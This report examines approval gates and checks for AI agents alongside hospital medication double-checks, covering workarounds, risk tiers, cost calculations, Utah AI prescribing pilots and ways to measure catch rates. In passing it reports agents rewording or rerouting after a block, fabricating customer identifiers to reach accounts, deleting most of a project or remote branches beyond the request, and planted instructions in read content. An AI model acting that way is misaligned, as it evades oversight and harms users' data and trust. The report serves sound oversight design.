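Zhong and colleagues conclude that too many prompts with too little information lead users to approve everything. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, may look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

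People can also remove a protection for a good reason and forget to restore it. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports can't show how often any of this happens, because people post about a lost project but not about the sessions in which they approved everything and nothing went wrong. For the same reason, the 80 reports of automatic approval don't establish that automatic approval is riskier than approving each step by hand. The study also didn't measure users' motives directly, although its explanation fits the large numbers of Claude Code users who had silenced prompts.

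Agents, too, have sometimes looked for another route after a check blocked them.

### When to repair, remove or enforce a check

When managers discover a workaround, it is more useful to watch someone try to follow the procedure and see where it fails than to remind everyone of the rule. Koppel and colleagues warn that repeating rules or adding new ones may not help, and advise that following a policy should almost always be easier than avoiding it.

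The manager also needs to know whether the workaround removes the protection. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, explain that scanning can prevent an error only if the nurse handles one patient at a time and completes all the verification steps before giving the drug. Preparing several patients' drugs together breaks that condition even if the nurse scans every packet.

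| Workaround | Likely fault in the check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a spare wristband barcode | The cart doesn't fit beside the bed, or the real wristband won't scan | Repair |
| Scanning one packet several times | The tablets supplied don't match the dose ordered | Repair |
| Always allowing the same test command | The prompt repeats a question the user has already answered | Remove |
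| Allowing every Python command | The prompt shows the command but not what it will do | Repair |
| Overriding a drug cabinet when there is no emergency | The emergency exit is too easy to use for other purposes | Enforce, but keep an exit |

Fixing a check makes sense when it catches serious mistakes but people can't reasonably carry it out. On the Norwegian wards, that would mean putting barcodes on the 22% of drugs that lack them before complaining about nurses who don't scan. The London ward where scanning improved gives this approach some support, but its campaign combined practical help with competition between colleagues, and either could have caused the improvement.

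For agents, a fix may involve moving the check to a point where the user has better information. Zhong and colleagues built software that holds an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them. It requires approval in advance only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the software held the changes in the other three for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user still has to do the final review, but sees which files changed instead of a command whose effects are hard to predict.

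Removing a check is reasonable when it seldom changes what anyone does and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Standing permissions can help identify such checks. If most programmers on a team have allowed the same harmless command, the team can drop that prompt for everyone. But a common permission isn't necessarily safe, as the rules for Python show, so someone has to consider the worst the command could do.

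Organizations should enforce a procedure only after making sure people can follow it. If a hospital blocked every dose without a wristband scan while wristbands kept getting wet or torn, nurses would have even more reason to keep spare copies of patients' barcodes. The logs would then show nearly perfect compliance, and the hospital would no longer know which patients nurses had identified by scanning their wristbands.

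Vanderbilt kept its override for emergencies but eventually made it harder to get a paralysing drug that way by mistake. In March 2018, it removed vecuronium from the drugs that staff could obtain by override. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because it judged that delays in an emergency would be more dangerous than the risk of a mix-up. In its plan of correction that November, it also changed the override search so that staff could find paralysing drugs only by typing "PARA". A nurse looking for Versed could no longer reach a paralysing drug by typing "VE", and a doctor who needed one urgently would be delayed only briefly.

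An agent's permission settings could work similarly. If turning off all checks affected only one named project and lasted only for the session, checks turned off for an afternoon's experiment would be back on when the agent next worked on a live database.

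## Choosing which actions to check, with a worked example

If a gate stops an agent too often, people ignore it or switch it off, so a designer has to decide which calls can run without one. Hospitals make a similar decision about double checks, usually by using a list of drugs.

### High-alert drugs

ISMP publishes a list of high-alert drugs, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when used in error. The list includes insulin, opioids, chemotherapy and drugs that prevent clotting, such as heparin. Nurses don't necessarily make more mistakes with these drugs than with others, but the mistakes do more damage.

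Such lists tend to grow. After an error harms a patient, adding the drug to the list is quick and shows that the hospital has acted, while anyone who removes a drug risks blame for the next error. At the Sydney children's hospital in Westbrook's ward study, policy required a double check for 69% of doses. When checks are that common, nurses can no longer treat them as a sign that a dose is unusually dangerous.

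A hospital could limit the amount of checking instead of the number of drugs that require it. In Sydney, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of a second nurse's time. At that rate, a ward that could spare about two hours a day could do 20 checks. Anyone who wanted to add a drug would then have to say which checks to drop.

### Which tool calls are risky

For an agent, four questions about the call itself are more useful than a list of tools, which would be the closest equivalent, because the same tool can do something trivial or disastrous depending on its arguments.

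| Question | Less need for a check | More need for a check |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the possible harm? | A refund of $40 | A refund of $40,000 |
| Can someone undo it? | An edit to a file with saved earlier versions | An email to a customer |
| How many people does it affect? | A draft that only the user sees | A price change on a public website |
| Did the user name the exact target? | "Delete orders-test" | "Clean up the old databases" |

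The answers matter most in combination. Anthropic describes a user who asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on a remote server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The same guess would have done no harm if the user had asked for a list of old branches.

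A reversible action can still do damage if nobody notices the mistake in time. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website, but hundreds of customers may have ordered at that price before it does.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts calls into three tiers: read-only tools, edits inside the project, and everything else. A checker model reviews only the third tier, using more than twenty default rules about what to block. The rules cover irreversible destruction and data leaks, weakening security (such as by turning off logs), trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Narrow exceptions allow routine actions, such as installing software that the project already lists.

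The first tier isn't entirely safe, because a web page or file can contain planted instructions. Anthropic therefore scans what the agent reads and warns the agent if the text looks like an attempt to take control of it. An agent that handles medical records would need a stricter first tier, since just opening the wrong patient's file breaches privacy.

### How many actions are irreversible

At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, an agent making 5,000 calls a day would make about 40 irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails are harmless. Checking every irreversible call would waste effort on many of them and could miss reversible calls that do damage quickly.

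Human involvement seems to be less common in more complex work. Anthropic found signs of it in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but a long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong and makes approving each step less practical.

General risk scores are also a poor substitute for knowing what a particular company could lose. Claude rated the risk of groups of calls on a scale of 1 to 10, and autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 while releasing fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A company trading its own savings would probably rate the trading as riskier than the fixes.

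Software can help sort tools into tiers, but it makes mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system in which a language model reads each tool's description and labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the system missed 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When the model labelled ten difficult tools repeatedly, its action labels changed for five of them. The system also labels tools rather than individual calls, so it can't distinguish a $5 payment from a $50,000 one. A company with a few dozen tools would do better to have a person label them once and use fixed rules to check each call's arguments.

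### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation can show whether a check is worthwhile. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, c the share of wrong actions the check catches, and L the average loss from a wrong action. Let k be the cost of checking one action, f the false alarm rate, and d the cost of a false alarm.

On average, the check saves p·c·L per action, because a share p of actions is wrong, the check catches a share c of those, and each catch avoids a loss of L. It costs k every time. It also wrongly stops a share (1 − p)·f of all actions, at a cost of d each. The check therefore pays when:

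p·c·L > k + (1 − p)·f·d

High-alert lists identify drugs with a large L. Under the rule, a large L alone doesn't justify a check, because checking a dangerous drug can still be a waste if errors are extremely rare or the check hardly ever catches them.

People often can't put a price on a loss, for instance when an agent exposes someone's medical history. They can turn the rule around and calculate how bad a mistake would have to be to justify the check:

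L > (k + (1 − p)·f·d) / (p·c)

If the answer is $50, a check that protects medical histories is clearly worthwhile, and nobody has to decide exactly what a medical history is worth.

The rule uses averages, so it treats a thousand losses of $3,000 the same as one loss of $3 million. A company that could survive the small losses but not the large one should check very large payments even when a check isn't worthwhile under the rule.

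The rule also treats the catch rate, c, as fixed, but each extra prompt may lower a person's catch rate for all the others. Suppose a person checks 100 similar actions and catches half of the wrong ones. If adding one more check lowers the catch rate by half a percentage point, the person can expect to catch no more errors than before, because 49.5% of 101 is slightly less than 50% of 100.

### A worked example with 400 payments a day

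Suppose a company's agent makes 400 payments a day, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $3,000. Without a gate, the company loses $6,000 a day on two wrong payments. The inputs in this example are invented.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of staff time | $1 a minute |
| Person approving all 400 payments | 2 minutes each, catches 25% of wrong payments |
| Fixed rules | No running cost, catch 60% of wrong payments |
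| Person examining the ten riskiest payments that pass the rules | 10 minutes each, catches 65% of the wrong ones among them |
| Share of the rules' misses that are among those ten | Half |
| False alarm rate of every check | 1% |
| Time to clear a false alarm | 20 minutes |

The catch rates for people are only loosely based on evidence. The 25% is higher than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved with approval prompts. The 65% is close to the result for a single nurse in Westbrook's trial, where checking was the task.

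When a person approves everything, each check saves $3.75 on average (0.005 × 0.25 × $3,000) but costs $2.00 in reading time and $0.20 in false alarms (0.995 × 0.01 × $20). The net saving is only $1.55 per payment, or $620 a day. Fixed rules save $9.00 per payment and cost only the $0.20 in false alarms.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments per day | Daily loss | Staff time per day | Loss plus staff cost |
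|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 2.00 | $6,000 | None | $6,000 |
| Person approves all 400 | 1.50 | $4,500 | 14.7 hours | $5,380 |
| Fixed rules alone | 0.80 | $2,400 | 1.3 hours | $2,480 |
| Fixed rules, and a person for the ten riskiest | 0.54 | $1,620 | 3.0 hours | $1,800 |

Requiring staff to approve everything takes nearly two full-time employees and still lets through three-quarters of the wrong payments. The best arrangement uses about a fifth of that staff time and cuts the loss by 73%.

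The ranking depends heavily on how well the person checks. This table varies only the catch rate of the person who approves all 400 payments.

| Person's catch rate | Loss plus staff cost | Place among the four arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6,580 | Last |
| 13.6% | $6,060 | Last |
| 25% | $5,380 | Third |
| 66% | $2,920 | Third |
| 80% | $2,080 | Second |
| 90% | $1,480 | First |

Paying someone to review every payment is worse than having no gate if they catch less than about 15% of the wrong ones. The testers' average falls just below that threshold, though only because of the invented costs. The person has to catch more than 73% to do better than fixed rules alone, and more than 85% to do better than the combination. The rules have to catch only 12% of wrong payments to be a better choice than a person who reviews every payment and catches 25%.

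The combination works only if the company can tell which payments are risky. Ten payments chosen at random from those that passed the rules would contain about 0.02 wrong ones a day. Checking them would save about $40 a day and cost $102. To break even, the ten would have to contain about 7% of the mistakes that the rules missed, nearly three times as many as a random ten would. It would be sensible to start with payments that involve new payees, recently changed bank details or unusually large amounts.

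Examining more than ten payments a day could also mean catching fewer mistakes. Suppose the next ten riskiest payments contain another 0.1 wrong ones a day. At a 65% catch rate, examining them would save $195 for about $102 of staff time. But if doubling the number of reviews lowered the catch rate to 50%, the company would spend that extra $102 a day and the person would catch 0.25 wrong payments among the twenty, compared with 0.26 among the original ten.

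### What happens after a block

The example assumes that stopping a wrong payment avoids the whole loss, but the agent may then fail the task or find another wrong way to finish it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the study Dantas and colleagues describe, found that a gate blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions but that agents rarely finished a task both safely and correctly.

The researchers ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In the simplest set-up, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In the strictest set-up, the same model also planned each step and checked the proposed action against the company's policy. If the check rejected an action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections in a row the last version ran anyway.

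| Agent and tasks | All successes, no gate | All successes, with gate | Safe successes, no gate | Safe successes, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The gate did not cause the low rate of safe success, because the agents almost never succeeded safely without it either. Overall success barely changed. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since agents with the gate used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Some of that increase came from the added planning step, not from checking.

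Most of the unsafe successes involved invented details. In one task, a customer was reluctant to give identifying information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up identifiers in 93.7% of its shop tasks.

This is hard to reconcile with a gate that stops 94% of unsafe actions. The rule that let an action run after three rejections applied in only 28 of 1,980 runs, so it can't explain the discrepancy. The gate probably missed many of the invented identifiers that a later audit counted as violations. Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a fixed rule that would reject any identifier the agent had not obtained from an earlier tool result.

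The agents also recovered poorly from blocks. With the strictest gate, they completed 17% to 24% of the tasks that included a rejection or a software error, except that GLM-4-9B completed only 6% of such shop tasks. Tasks with a rejection or error may have been harder to begin with. Larger models may also recover better, as the radiology agents often did by rewording a blocked entry.

In the break-even rule, c should therefore count only the mistakes that stay stopped. If the payment rules stopped 60% of wrong payments but the agent got a third of the stopped payments through on a second attempt, the effective catch rate would be 40%, and the daily loss with rules alone would rise from $2,400 to $3,600.

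The extra computing matters less when mistakes are expensive. If a gate raised the computing cost of handling a payment from 10 cents to 28 cents, the extra 18 cents would be tiny compared with the average loss of $15 per payment without a gate. For a web search, the same 18 cents could easily exceed the benefit of checking.

### Letting users write the rules

A company can calculate its losses from records of past payments, but someone whose agent handles personal email and shopping has no such records. These users could instead decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry.

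Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the group to decide. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

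| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model filtered the prompts | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who approved actions individually (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with the model filter was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules did not save a measurable amount of time once Yan included the time people spent choosing them.

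Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still got ordinary prompts for most decisions. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

A firm rule would have helped most with private information, because none of the tasks required it. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never" and nothing else had changed, the group would have blocked 54% of unrequested actions instead of 40%. The participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rules, because they hadn't yet seen the day's tasks.

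The study doesn't explain why this group approved more. People who had just written rules may have felt protected, but those who chose "ask" may also have been more willing to approve in the first place. Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the gap with the group that approved everything was similar, at 25.0 points.

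An unrequested action isn't always harmful or unwelcome, either. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, as did 88% of those asked to approve every action. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass. The results for private messages are more worrying, since 17 of 23 people let the agent read them although no task required it.

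A better set-up screen could show users examples of what each rule would cover. Yan suggests warning them how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to produce, and proposing a narrower rule when they keep giving the same answer. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, for example, the agent could offer to stop asking about that colleague but still ask about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the new rule.

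### Utah's gradual reduction in medical review

A check can also become lighter as evidence about the agent accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

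Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from a mistake. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm. The liability term matters because a company that saved money by dropping a check while patients bore the losses would have a reason to drop it too early.

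A few hundred patients are too few to rule out rare dangers. Even if physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance among the first 500. It would take about 3,000 patients without serious harm to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

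Another Utah pilot has explicit standards for moving between stages. The company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the pilot advances only if they agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the pilot moves to monthly random samples if agreement is above 99%. The first standard allows at most four disagreements, and with four the true disagreement rate could still be about 4%.

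Agreement is also an ambiguous measure. A physician who approved everything without reading would agree 100% of the time, so the check would end soonest with the least careful reviewer. For at least some cases, physicians should write down their own decision before seeing the AI's. The standard should also treat a dangerous renewal as a worse error than a needless referral to a doctor.

An earlier pilot shows how the method of counting agreement can change the result. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figure rises to 97%, still below Legion's 98% standard, if approval by either of two physicians is enough. But the second physician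 saw only cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the figure.

The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a person, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce false alarms but could also let through more unsafe ones, so the company should test the adjusted system before relaxing the review.

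The physicians who produced these figures worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, saying it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was in use. The state defended its vetting and set up a joint working group with the board. After seven months, physicians were still reviewing the AI's decisions in the first phase.

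### What evidence each step needs

If a physician reviews an agent's actions afterward instead of approving them in advance, a mistake can reach the patient before the physician sees it. Before making this change, there should be evidence that serious mistakes are rare and that reviewers can correct those that occur before they do lasting damage. Prescribing a skin cream may meet this standard, because a patient can stop using it if it causes irritation. Making a large payment probably would not, however good the agent's record, because money sent to a forger's account may be gone within minutes.

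When a company moves to checking samples, nobody reviews most decisions. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and two of them are harmful. A weekly random sample of 50 would include a harmful one about once every ten weeks. Before moving to samples, a company needs another way to learn about harm, such as complaints or reports from pharmacists, and a sample large enough to reveal a worsening error rate soon enough.

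Some cases should keep their checks at every stage. Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, or if the patient asks for a person. Similarly, a company that moved to checking only a sample of its agent's routine payments could still require approval for any payment to a new bank account.

Lighter review should also apply only to the system and tasks whose record justified it. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, but its record with tablets would be weak evidence of how well it handles injections. If a payment agent receives a new model or starts paying suppliers in another country, the company should go back to approving the affected payments in advance until it has new evidence.

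## Measuring whether a check works

Before relaxing a check, a company has to find out what it catches. Recording whether someone did the check is much easier but can be very misleading. In Westbrook's ward study, nurses double-checked 93.5% of the doses that required it, and errors were as common in those doses as in the rest.

A check can also be counted as done when little of it happened. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid while looking for planted errors. The double check had seven items, and participants completed a median of one. About half checked the dose, and each of the other items was completed by fewer than 30%. A form with a single box for "double check done" would not show how few items were completed.

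A check stops a share s × c of all wrong actions, where s is the share that go through the check and c is the share of those that it catches. A check that covers 95% of wrong actions and catches 10% of those stops 9.5% of the total, while one that covers 60% and catches half of those stops 30%. A manager who looked only at compliance would probably prefer the first check, even though it stops fewer wrong actions.

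### What a scanning target shows

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that rates hospitals on safety, expects hospitals to scan both the patient and the drug for at least 95% of doses. A rate well below that is a useful warning, and on the Norwegian wards it led researchers to the drugs that had no barcode. A high rate shows that staff can usually complete the scan with the labels and scanners they have, which matters because a skipped scan can't catch an error.

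The scanning rate includes scans of a spare patient wristband on a doorjamb and scans where the nurse dismissed a warning, but it leaves out doses that were never given. Leapfrog also asks hospitals what they do to prevent workarounds.

The unscanned 5% of doses can contain much more than 5% of the errors. Suppose nurses give 10,000 doses, 100 of which are the wrong drug, and scan 9,500 of them. If the errors are spread evenly, scanning could catch at most 95. If nurses skip scans mainly when rushed, and 40 of the errors are among the 500 unscanned doses, scanning could catch at most 60. The hospital meets the target in both cases. It would learn more by also recording which doses go unscanned and how often a warning changes what the nurse does.

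### Four ways to count medication errors

A hospital has to count errors to find out whether a check makes patients safer, and the result depends heavily on the counting method.

| Method | How it works | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Staff report the errors they notice | Errors that nobody notices or has time to report |
| Chart review | Reviewers read patients' records afterwards | Errors that left no trace in the record |
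| Direct observation | An observer watches each dose and compares it with the order | Harmful orders that the nurse followed correctly |
| Planted errors | Researchers insert known, harmless errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) compared the first three methods at two Australian children's hospitals. Observers watched nurses give 5,137 doses and recorded 2,883 clinical errors, including 144 associated with harm to a child. None of the 2,883 had an incident report. Auditors found 11,302 prescribing errors in patients' records, of which 36 had a report. The observed doses probably come from the same rounds as Westbrook's ward study, so the two studies are not independent evidence about nurses' error rates.

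Most errors went unreported because nobody noticed them. Staff detected 580 (26%) of the 2,224 prescribing errors that could have been serious, and reported only 25 of those 580, or about 4%. Of 40 prescribing errors associated with actual harm, staff detected seven and reported four.

Incident reports can therefore rise even when errors fall. Suppose staff on a ward make 1,000 errors a month and report three of them. A new check halves the errors but also makes staff more alert, so they report five of the remaining 500. Reports are still useful for learning how a particular error happened, as the nurse's prompt report at Vanderbilt was.

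The more thorough methods also find different cases from each other. Jha and colleagues (1998) identified 617 cases of harm from drugs by combining several methods. Chart review found 65% of them, automated searches of computer records 45%, and voluntary reports 4%. Only 12% turned up in both the chart review and the automated searches.

*Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* rates direct observation as more objective and reliable than charts or reports, though very time-consuming. Observers divide the number of errors by the doses given plus the doses omitted, so a forgotten dose counts too. *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* warns that nurses may behave differently because someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). If they check more thoroughly than usual, a study will overstate how well the check normally works.

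Planting errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate, and it can also work outside a simulation. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues, 2013) tested 57 pharmacies with invented patients whose records contained 40 prescribing errors in total. It measured how often staff detected an error and how often they then handled it correctly. A test of an agent's gate should also measure both, because an agent may respond to a correct block by making a different mistake.

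### Seven measures for an agent's gate

Each of these measures can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | What to count | Value that looks good | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted wrong calls that the gate stops | 100% | The gate stops everything, or the planted errors are obvious |
| False alarm rate | Correct calls that the gate stops | 0% | The gate approves everything |
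| Justified blocks | Share of blocked calls that were wrong | 100% | The gate blocks only blatant errors |
| Decision time | Time between the request and the answer | Two seconds | The user clicks without reading |
| Overrides | Blocks that someone lifts | None | Nobody can lift a block, or people have given up trying |
| Disabled checks | Sessions that run with the gate off | None | People have moved the work to a tool that keeps no log |
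| Remaining harm | Losses from calls that the gate allowed | None | Nobody has looked for them |

Someone has to judge whether each block was justified, preferably without knowing what the gate decided. The share of blocks that are justified also falls when errors are rarer, as it does with prescribing alerts. In the radiology study, about a third of the blocks were justified, but nearly half of the cases contained a planted false statement.

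A count of blocks is hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block by auto mode's checker, and takes this as evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier tests, a session with 26 safe calls has a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶). Gusto's sessions may be shorter and its false alarm rate lower, so this doesn't show that the blocks were needless. Someone would have to examine a sample of them to find out.

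Remaining harm is the most important measure and the hardest to count. Comparing two independent sources can give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Suppose an audit finds 20 wrong payments and suppliers' complaints reveal 10, five of which the audit also found. The complaints revealed a quarter of the audit's 20. If they revealed the same share of all wrong payments, there were about 40, of which about 15 appeared in neither source. If large mistakes are more likely to turn up in both sources, the true total is higher.

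### Testing the people who approve an agent's actions

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks and other financial firms describe each agent in a standard form that others can test. The description includes how independently the agent works. At one level of independence, a person approves every action that matters. At the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

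Under the proposal, a firm could claim the first level only if its approval log showed that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approved by reflex, the firm would have to classify the agent at the more independent level, even if the software was set to request approval.

The firm would also test reviewers by occasionally inserting a proposal with a significant mistake. For an agent that fills in loan applications, this could be an income that doesn't match the applicant's payslip. The software would record the reviewer's decision and keep the planted entry out of the real application. Unlike Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, this would measure people doing their own jobs.

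Hsu and colleagues present no results and acknowledge that the thresholds need testing in real firms. They also ask whether these tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. They want protections for employees and safeguards against using the test results as punishment. These protections matter for accuracy as well as fairness, because a reviewer who fears losing a bonus may start rejecting anything unusual. That would raise the catch rate, but it could also cause enough false alarms to make the review worse overall.

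Planting many errors would probably make reviewers more alert than they normally are. In the earlier example, an average of two of the 400 daily payments are wrong, so planting 20 more a day would make wrong payments eleven times as common. Planting one a day would change the work much less and still provide 100 results in 100 working days.

### How many tests are enough

A measured rate can differ from the true one by chance, especially in a small test. If a gate misses x of n wrong actions, its measured miss rate is p = x/n. The Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives this 95% confidence interval:

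(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 9 misses in 52 actions, p is 0.173 and z²/n is 0.074. The middle of the interval is (0.173 + 0.037) / 1.074, or 19.6%. The term after the ± sign, divided by 1.074, is 10.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. Anthropic gives only the rounded figure of 17%, so the count of nine is an inference.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
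|---|---|---|
| 9 misses in 52 real actions | 17.3% | 9.4% to 29.7% |
| 143 catches in 1,053 planted commands | 13.6% | 11.6% to 15.8% |
| 40 false alarms in 10,000 ordinary calls | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |

The test with 1,053 people was about 20 times as large as the one with 52 actions, and its interval is about a fifth as wide. As a rule, halving the width takes four times as many cases. False alarms are easy to measure because ordinary calls are plentiful. Anthropic says its set of real dangerous actions is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it.

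A perfect score also doesn't show that a gate never misses an error, and the same limit applies to the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot. If a gate's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of 100 planted errors is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 3%, that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect score can't confidently rule out a rate that high. More generally, if a gate catches all n planted errors, a miss rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible.

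These formulas assume that the tests are independent. Suppose a designer writes ten basic errors and words each one ten ways. If the gate always gives the same answer to every version of an error, the 100 tests are only as informative as ten. A perfect score would then be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

### Why the same checker gets different scores

A confidence interval covers variation due to chance but not variation due to the choice of test. Auto mode's checker missed 17% of the 52 real actions, 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data, 11% of the commands planted in the study of testers, and 7% of Apollo Research's attacks after improvements. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real use. It also changed the checker between some of these tests, so not all of the variation comes from the test sets.

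A miss rate is an average over different kinds of error, and whoever builds the test chooses the mix. Suppose a checker misses 2% of blatant errors and 60% of errors where it is unclear what the user permitted. It would miss 7.8% of all errors on a test where 90% are blatant (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%), but 31% on a test with equal numbers of each kind.

Something like this could explain part of the difference between Anthropic's tests. Most of the misses that the company examined in its early tests were mistakes about consent, and the clearly dangerous commands in the study of testers probably left less room for such mistakes. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions (73.8% to 87.4%). They attribute this result to the different workload and do not think it contradicts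 Anthropic's figure.

People's scores also depend on what the test covers. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy, 60% noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record, and 63% noticed an expired drug, while 95% drew up the correct volume. A simulation that tested only the volume would have made the same staff look nearly perfect. Nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates, and doctors were better at noticing allergies.

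To estimate how well a gate would work for its own agent, a company therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error. It can then use records of the agent's past mistakes to weight each rate by how often the agent makes that kind of error.

### A trial that would settle more

No trial has yet randomly assigned gates to people using agents for real work and then counted the harm. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell what a gate changed. For example, Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but programmers who were already more productive may have been more likely to adopt it.

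*Shall We Approve?* (2026) is a useful laboratory example of how to compare approval gates. Most of the gates it compares run inside the same software and judge commands from the same agent model. The software reverses a blocked command and gives the agent the reason. Only the approval step differs among these gates, so a difference in results is good evidence about the gate. Auto mode ran separately in Claude Code, with a GPT-5.6 model as its checker, so its score may not apply to the version Anthropic's customers use.

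A field trial could apply the same idea to teams that supervise payment agents at several companies. Each team would try three arrangements in random order, for a few months each: fixed rules alone, fixed rules with a checker model, and fixed rules with a person who examines the ten riskiest payments a day. Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning single payments, because prompts from one arrangement could tire people and affect how they respond under another. All three arrangements include the fixed rules, so no team would lose basic protection.

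The researchers would plant the same kinds of error in each arrangement, such as a changed bank account, a duplicate invoice and an amount that contradicts the original request. They would also plant some unusual but correct payments to measure false alarms. Someone independent of the gate's maker should write both the faulty and the correct payments. The software would cancel any planted payment that got through.

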